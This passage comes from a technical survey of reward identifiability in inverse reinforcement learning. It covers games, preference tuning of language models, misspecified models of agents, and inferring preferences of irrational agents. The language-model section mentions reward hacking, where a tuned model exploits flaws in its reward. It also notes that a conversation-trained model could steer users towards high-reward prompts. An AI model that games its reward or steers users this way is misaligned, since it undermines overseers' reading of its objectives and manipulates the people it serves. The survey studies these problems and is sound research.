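If the observer sees two agents with the same quadratic reward but different systems or discount factors, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when neither their vectors x₁ nor their vectors x₂ are parallel. The sign error in the published formula for x₁ matters when the systems differ. With γ = 0.9, the systems s' = s + a + Z and s' = 10a + Z have x₁ = (−0.1, 0.9) and (−1, 9), which are parallel. Adding 0.1s − 0.9a to the reward doesn't change behaviour in either system, so the reward is not identifiable. The published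 formula gives (1.9, 0.9) and (1, 9), which are not parallel, so using it would lead to the wrong conclusion that the reward is identifiable.

Cao and colleagues conclude that two different discount factors are always enough when the system is the same. For discount factors γ and γ', the vectors x₁ are parallel exactly when

(γμ_s − 1)γ'μ_a − (γ'μ_s − 1)γμ_a = μ_a(γ − γ')

is zero. The conclusion therefore holds if μ_a ≠ 0, in which case the vectors x₂ are not parallel either. It fails if μ_a = 0, when the action has no effect on the mean of the next state. Every x₁ then has the form (γμ_s − 1, 0), and no number of discount factors reveals the coefficient of s.

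Such an agent might still control the noise if σ_a ≠ 0. Suppose it wants s to be close to some target. Its behaviour shows how much it dislikes being off target, because that determines how hard it works to reduce the noise. But the location of the target never affects its choices, since the agent can't move the average of s towards the target.

### Zero-sum games

With two players, each one's best choice depends on what the other does. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, study games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both receive an entropy bonus with weight λ. Let R(a,b) be the first player's payoff, and let μ and ν be the players' probabilities for their actions. In equilibrium, each player responds to the other's probabilities with the usual exponential formula, and taking logarithms gives

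Σ (R(a,b) − R(1,b)) ν(b) = λ log(μ(a)/μ(1)), summing over b,

for each action a of the first player other than action 1. The second player's choices give similar equations with the opposite sign. Once the observer knows both players' probabilities, all of these equations are linear in R.

If the players have m₁ and m₂ actions, there are m₁m₂ unknown payoffs but only m₁ + m₂ − 2 equations. With ten actions each, behaviour determines 18 dimensions of the payoffs and leaves 82 undetermined, even though the game lasts only one round. For a single agent choosing once among 100 actions, only an additive constant would be undetermined. The difference arises because the observer sees how well each action does on average against the opponent's mix of actions, but not how well it does against each one separately.

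Matching pennies is an extreme case. The first player wins k if two coins show the same side and loses k otherwise. Both players choose heads half the time for every k, so their behaviour reveals neither the stakes nor, if k may be negative, which player wants the coins to match.

Liao and colleagues narrow the possibilities by assuming that the payoff is a weighted sum of d known features. They stack the coefficients of the equations in a matrix with one column for each feature, and prove that the weights are unique if and only if the matrix has rank d. This requires d to be at most m₁ + m₂ − 2. In matching pennies, the only feature is the pattern of wins and losses, and its column is zero, so the rank condition fails. If two heads pay double, the column is no longer zero and the observer can recover the stakes. Unlike the rank conditions for a single agent, this one depends on the observed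 strategies, and therefore on the unknown payoffs.

They extend the result to games with several rounds, in which the players' actions also affect the next state. They assume that both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in the features, and again require rank d in every round. But the rank can never be d under these assumptions, because the probabilities of all next states add up to 1, so some weighted sum of the features equals 1 for every state and pair of actions. The equations only compare actions within a state, so this sum cancels from all of them, and the rank is at most d − 1.

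A corrected condition requires rank d − 1 in each round from the one of interest to the last. Each round's action values and rewards are then unique up to a constant. This condition is harder to meet than it may look, because any combination of features that depends on the state alone also cancels. The observer therefore has to rule out potential shaping by assuming features that cannot express a non-constant potential.

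When the rank is too low, Liao and colleagues estimate the whole set of weights that fit the observed play, within a bound on the weights' size. For a one-round game observed N times, the estimated set approaches the true set at a rate of about 1/√N, but more observations don't shrink the true set.

Predictions are also less reliable in games. According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), the effect of adding known amounts to the players' payoffs may not be uniquely determined in a game, though it is safe to predict for a single agent. The shaping subspace may explain this, because it depends on a firm's transition probabilities, which include its rivals' behaviour. When a subsidy changes what the rivals do, those probabilities change, and a shaping term that previously had no effect on the firm's choices can now affect them.

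### Language models

Developers often tune a language model by giving it rewards for its responses and a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the model before tuning. This is relative-entropy regularisation, with the reference model as the default policy π₀. If x is the prompt and y the response, the ideal tuned model gives y the probability π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/λ)/Z(x), where the factor Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The reward is therefore

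r(x,y) = λ log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + λ log Z(x).

Rafailov and colleagues built a popular tuning method, direct preference optimisation, on this formula in 2023. The method is the one-step case of the earlier result, where the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and no further state follows. With γ = 0, the matrix E − γP is E, so the hidden changes are all the functions f(x) of the prompt x.

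Suppose tuning makes one response to a prompt three times as likely as before and another half as likely. The first response's reward is then λ log 6 higher than the second's. No such calculation can compare responses to different prompts, so an observer can't tell whether being asked for a poem brings a higher reward than being asked for a computer program.

This doesn't matter as long as the model doesn't influence the prompts. But in a conversation, each reply affects what the user asks next. A model trained to maximise r(x,y) + f(x) over a whole conversation would steer the user towards prompts with a high f(x), unlike one trained on r(x,y) alone.

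Less of the reward can be recovered if it can be attached to single tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time. The state is then the text so far, and each token leads to exactly one next state, so Kim and colleagues' result for deterministic environments applies. The total reward of a response is known up to a constant that depends on the prompt. How the total divides among the tokens remains unknown, because any potential that depends on the unfinished text can move reward from one token to another.

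*IR³* (2026) is one of several recent methods that try to infer the objectives of tuned models. It aims to detect and reduce reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward. The method trains a separate network to represent the reward. For each prompt, the network receives one response from the tuned model and several from the original one, and learns to pick out the tuned model's response. The factor Z(x) cancels from this comparison, which makes the method practical. But any f(x) added to the network's scores also cancels, so the training data can't determine f(x), and the scores for different prompts aren't comparable. *IR³* acknowledges that several rewards can lead to the same policy.

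*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) measures the ambiguity instead of picking one reward. It starts with a normal distribution over the weights of a feature-based reward, updates it with pairs of completions, and treats the width of the result as a measure of non-identifiability. But some of that width comes from limited data and shrinks as more pairs are added. The rest lies in directions that no pair can reveal, because changing the weights in those directions never changes the difference in reward between the two completions. In those directions the exact posterior stays as wide as the initial distribution, so its width reflects the auditor's starting assumption. Computing the null space of the matrix of feature differences would separate the two sources of uncertainty.

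*Learning from Failures* (2025) criticises earlier work for treating all preference pairs equally, which leaves it with the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning. It uses failures as constraints that a candidate reward must satisfy, and reports that this provably improves identifiability. Such constraints can exclude rewards that rank responses wrongly. But if they only compare responses to the same prompt, they can't determine f(x), the part of the reward that depends only on the prompt, because it is the same for both responses. To learn f(x) from behaviour, an observer would need a model tuned on the same reward in a setting where its responses influence which prompts come next.

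## What if the agent does not choose in the way assumed?

All the conditions so far rely on a known rule that turns a reward into behaviour. For example, the observer assumes that the agent is entropy-regularised with a particular λ and γ. Skalse and Abate call such a rule a behavioural model, and argue that no realistic model of people will be completely accurate. The rewards inferred from a slightly wrong model may be slightly wrong, badly wrong or still good enough, depending on the kind of error.

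### Unknown λ and γ

If the observer doesn't know λ, the rewards that fit the policy are those in λ log π + U for some λ > 0. This adds one hidden dimension, the scale of the reward, unless the agent chooses uniformly at random. Suppose the observer of the two-state example knows that the reward depends only on the state. An agent whose reward is g higher in state 1 moves to state 1 with log-odds γg/λ, which the observer measures as 0.9. If the observer assumes λ = 2 instead of 1, it infers g = 2 instead of 1.

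This error is often harmless. The inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly, and the observer overestimates the reward and the agent's randomness by the same factor, so the prediction for the swapped environment is still 71%. The error matters when someone adds a reward of known size. With the earlier subsidy of 0.5 for being in state 0, this observer predicts a 66% chance of heading for state 1, when the true chance is 61%. The observer could also calculate λ from the agent's response to the subsidy, since the log-odds of heading for state 1 fall by 0.45 = 0.9 × 0.5/λ.

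If the observer knows λ but assumes the wrong discount factor γ, the inferred gap is 0.9/γ. Assuming γ = 0.5 instead of 0.9, for example, gives a gap of 1.8 when the true gap is 1. This wrong answer is unique up to a constant and fits the policy perfectly. The observer cannot detect the mistake from the policy, because the test for a state-only reward in this example does not depend on γ. The error again affects only the scale here. If the observer keeps using 0.5, the prediction for the swapped environment is correct, but combining the inferred gap of 1.8 with the true discount factor gives a wrong prediction of 83%.

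In larger environments, a wrong discount factor can distort the reward inferred from an agent's behaviour. Suppose a perfect maximiser with γ = 0.9 takes a reward of 1 now over a reward of 2 in ten steps, because discounting reduces the later reward's value to 0.70. An observer who assumes γ = 0.99 underestimates this discounting and must conclude that the later reward is less than 1.11.

### Two kinds of noisy agent

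Many algorithms assume a Boltzmann-rational agent, which takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q*(s,a)/λ), where Q*(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and choosing perfectly from then on. This agent makes errors but plans as if it will make no more. An entropy-regularised agent instead includes the entropy bonus from its own future randomness when it values an action.

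Skalse and colleagues prove that potential shaping and S'-redistribution are the only changes to the reward that leave either kind of agent's behaviour unchanged. For a perfect maximiser, the set of such changes is larger. Noise helps the observer here because its amount depends on the reward. Errors made at a fixed rate, regardless of how much reward they lose, would add no information.

In the two-state example, Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularised agents with the true reward behave identically. In general they do not, and an observer who confuses them infers the wrong reward. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, the value v(s) of a state equals the value of its best action, so the rewards that fit are

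r(s,a) = λ log(π(a|s)/max π(·|s)) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s').

This formula adds the term −λ log max π(·|s) to the one for an entropy-regularised agent. The term is close to zero in states where the agent nearly always takes the same action and reaches λ log m where the agent chooses uniformly at random. An observer who mistakes an entropy-regularised agent for a Boltzmann-rational one will therefore think that the agent likes being in states where it acts unpredictably.

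For example, suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1 enters one of two rooms and makes one last choice there. In the first room, one action earns 1 and the other −10. In the second, both earn 0.9. A perfect maximiser enters the first room. A Boltzmann-rational agent enters the second 48% of the time, but an entropy-regularised agent does so 63% of the time, because it can choose at random there and collect the entropy bonus without losing reward. An observer who knows that entering a room earns nothing, but wrongly assumes Boltzmann rationality, would infer from the 63% that the second room's best action earns 0.59 more than the first's, when it actually earns 0.1 less.

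### Tolerable errors

Skalse and Abate work out which mistakes about the agent are tolerable. A mistake is tolerable if every reward the observer might infer is equivalent to the true one for the intended use. They consider using the reward to rank all policies and to find the best ones, both within the observed environment.

| Assumed agent | Mistakes that leave the whole ranking correct | Mistakes that leave the best policies correct |
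|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximiser | none | none |
| Boltzmann-rational | wrong λ | any agent that uses every action and takes the best ones most often |
| Entropy-regularised | wrong λ | wrong λ, and others with no simple description |

The Boltzmann model can thus still identify the best policy when the agent's noise takes a different form, as long as the agent favours the best actions. The entropy-regularised agent in the example with two rooms violates this condition because it usually enters the worse room.

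Two models that always predict similar policies can still lead to dissimilar rewards, and Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen for every continuous behavioural model. In the two-state example, an agent that gets a reward of 0.01 in state 1 goes there 50.2% of the time, and one that gets −0.01 goes there 49.8% of the time, so a tiny change in the policy reverses the inferred preference. The proof relies on such nearly indifferent agents. Skalse and Abate consider them unlikely in practice and suggest excluding rewards below some minimum size.

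### Small errors in discounting or transition probabilities

Errors in γ or the transition probabilities are more serious. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between the true and inferred rewards after removing potential shaping, S'-redistribution and scale from both. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer's γ or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, the observer cannot guarantee any bound below 0.5 on this distance. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between what remains of the two rewards.

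They explain the role of the discount factor with an environment in which the agent can go from a first state to a last one directly or through a middle state. Suppose the reward for entering the middle state increases by 0.9x and the reward for leaving it decreases by x. For an agent with γ = 0.9, the detour's return changes by 0.9x − 0.9x = 0. For an agent with γ = 0.91, it changes by 0.9x − 0.91x = −0.01x, so the detour becomes worse by 10 if x is 1,000 and better by 10 if x is −1,000. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 may infer a reward with any value of x, and that reward can then lead an agent with γ = 0.91 to behave in almost any way.

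Skalse and Abate use a grid that wraps around at the edges to show what can happen when the observer is wrong about the transition probabilities. The observer believes that every move succeeds, but the agent sometimes slips diagonally. Suppose it slips 1% of the time, and its reward is −1 for landing directly to the right and 199 for landing diagonally to the right, with the signs reversed on the left. Moving right then earns 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 199 = 1 on average, so the agent tends to move right. The observer concludes that the agent likes landing directly to the right, when it dislikes this. In Skalse and Abate's version, the agent slips two thirds of the time, and much smaller rewards are enough to mislead the observer.

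Both examples need extreme rewards when the error is small. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, x is at most 2 in size, so the error of 0.01 in the discount factor changes the value of the detour by at most 0.02. The theorems therefore rule out a guarantee that holds for all rewards, but an observer who can bound the rewards in advance may still get a useful guarantee.

How the observer uses the inferred reward also matters. Skalse and Abate evaluate the true and the inferred reward with the same discount factor, which cannot match both the agent's and the observer's. If an observer of an entropy-regularised agent instead keeps using the slightly wrong γ in the same environment, any shaping term in the inferred reward cancels. What remains is λ log π, discounted at nearly the right rate, so the ranking of policies is close to the agent's. The ranking can be wrong when someone uses the inferred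 reward with a discount factor other than the one used to infer it, or with different transition probabilities.

### Agents whose preferences change with time

People may not discount by a constant factor. Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), describes them better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies agents with this and other discount rules in tasks that must end.

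Their example is a person who can buy a gym membership for −1, exercise for −16 and then enjoy the benefits for 30. Going home at any point earns 0 and ends the task. With k = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it is better than going home. After the purchase, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person now prefers to go home. Only exponential discounting never produces such reversals. What the person does depends on how they deal with the conflict:

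| Agent | How it chooses | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | follows the plan that was best at the start | buys and exercises |
| Naïve | makes a new best plan at every step and expects to keep to it | buys, then goes home |
| Sophisticated | foresees what it will do later | goes home at once |

Suppose someone buys a membership and then goes home. An observer who assumes that this person perfectly maximises exponentially discounted reward must conclude that the purchase itself is worth at least 0, when its true reward is −1.

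The reward can remain ambiguous even when the observer knows the right discount rule. For noisy versions of the naïve and sophisticated agents, Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards lead to the same policy exactly when their action values differ by a function of the state. This is the counterpart of potential shaping, but it has no simple formula, and the observer has to compute the reward changes that leave the policy the same by working backwards from the end of the task. Resolute agents are harder to analyse because their choice in a state can depend on the time, and Skalse and Abate leave open exactly which rewards give these agents the same policy.

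They also show that a reward inferred under one discount rule is generally unsafe to use under another. This holds in every environment where the agent can influence at least one transition, provided the two rules give a different relative weight to the next step. For any true reward, some other reward then leads to the same behaviour under the first rule but not under the second. A helper who observes an impulsive person therefore cannot work out from behaviour alone what that person would choose with consistent, exponential discounting.

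### Goals or irrationality?

So far the observer has known the general form of the agent's mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who has to infer both the reward and the planner, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner includes all of the agent's biases and errors. The observer knows the policy exactly and looks for a planner and a reward that together produce it.

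Any reward can be part of such a pair, because there is always a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is. If the agent in the two-state example always heads for state 1, all of these pairs fit:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| 1 in state 1, 0 in state 0 | maximises the discounted reward |
| −1 in state 1, 0 in state 0 | minimises the discounted reward |
| 1 for b in state 0 and a in state 1, otherwise 0 | takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
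| −1 for b in state 0 and a in state 1, otherwise 0 | takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| 0 everywhere | makes the observed moves whatever the reward |

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider a helper who has to act on behalf of such an agent. Citing a result by Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever policy the helper chooses, there is a possible reward under which that policy's loss is at least half the largest loss any policy could have under any reward.

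Scientists usually deal with an excess of hypotheses by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the hypothesis. Their argument has two steps:

1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward. This takes little extra code, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
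2. The pairs in the last three rows of the table can be written down directly from the policy with a few more lines of code. They are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.

Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner also takes little code, so the hypothesis that a person wants something and pursues it competently is about as simple as the hypothesis that they want the opposite and systematically fail to get it.

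These results assume a reasonable programming language, in which the operations used are short. "About as simple" allows the hypotheses' lengths to differ by some fixed number of bits. If each extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior probability, a ten-bit difference makes the shorter hypothesis about 1,000 times more probable a priori. A preference for simplicity could therefore happen to favour the right sign, but the argument does not guarantee this, and further observations that both hypotheses predict equally well cannot correct a preference for the wrong one.

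Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the simplest pairs. It would have to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, raises the price they will pay, and why this effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, both across and within cultures, so the policy alone may not settle such details. If the conjecture is true, a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong explanations, but the problem with reversed signs exists either way.

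### Varied environments and assumptions about the agent

Observing the agent in more environments rules out some of these explanations, such as a preference for particular moves. But an agent that minimises −r acts like one that maximises r in every environment, and a planner that ignores the reward can reproduce any behaviour in any environment. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore argue that this ambiguity may remain however many environments the observer sees, unlike the ambiguity when the planner is known.

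Varied environments are more useful when the observer is willing to assume a planner. The observer can then identify the reward up to a constant and also test the assumption, since a single reward has to explain the policies in all the environments. Passing the test does not prove the assumption, because a wrong λ fits as well as the right one in every environment.

Weak assumptions can exclude some explanations. If the agent does better than chance by its own standards, it cannot be minimising its reward. If its behaviour would change with its reward, it cannot be using a planner that makes the same moves whatever the reward. To determine how strong the agent's preferences are, the observer needs something closer to a complete behavioural model. Assumptions of this kind reflect a view about what counts as approximately rational, so Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative. They suggest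 that people share such assumptions, because people often agree about each other's irrationality.

A more accurate model of human errors should help. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues (2021) found large errors in inferred rewards when the assumed model was wrong, and smaller errors as the model became more accurate. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the model from data in a separate step, but met significant practical difficulties. One way to do this is to observe people in tasks where their reward is known, infer how they choose, and apply that model to other tasks. This requires assuming that people choose the same way across tasks, instead of assuming how they choose.

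### Asking as well as watching

An observer can also ask the agent to compare courses of action. In the two-state example, it is enough to ask whether the agent would rather take a or b once in state 0, with nothing afterwards. If the probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of the immediate reward, the answers give the same information as the last decision in a task of fixed length.

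Skalse and colleagues call one kind of data at least as informative as another if it distinguishes every pair of rewards that the other does. They apply the same test to uses of the data. The remaining ambiguity is harmless for a given use if all the rewards that the data cannot distinguish give the same result. The table applies this test to finding the best policy in the observed environment, where the reward may depend on the next state.

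| Data | What stays hidden | Enough to find the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of path segments of any length | rewards for impossible transitions | yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole paths | shaping with equal potential in all starting states; rewards for unreachable transitions | yes |
| Behaviour of a noisy agent | all potential shaping; S'-redistribution | yes |
| Behaviour of a perfect maximiser that uses all its best actions | every change that keeps the same actions best | yes |
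| Error-free comparisons of whole paths | at least scale and everything hidden by noisy comparisons of whole paths | not always |

Error-free comparisons can fail to identify an agent's objective when transitions are random. If someone always ranks outcome A above B and B above C, an observer still doesn't know whether they prefer B to an even chance of A or C. If the answers are noisy, the observer can infer how strongly the person prefers one outcome to another from how often they make errors.

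If each of two data sources has information about the agent's objective that the other lacks, combining them reveals more than either does alone. But Skalse and colleagues find that most sources leave similar ambiguities within one environment, so data from a second environment may add more than a second kind of data from the first.

Comparisons of short segments separate immediate from future reward, which watching an endless task in one environment cannot do. But the observer still needs a model of how answers depend on the reward. The formula for noisy answers has its own λ, and if λ is unknown, the reward's scale again cannot be recovered. Answering is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to it as well. A person who wants one thing and answers honestly gives the same answers as one who wants the opposite and always answers wrongly.
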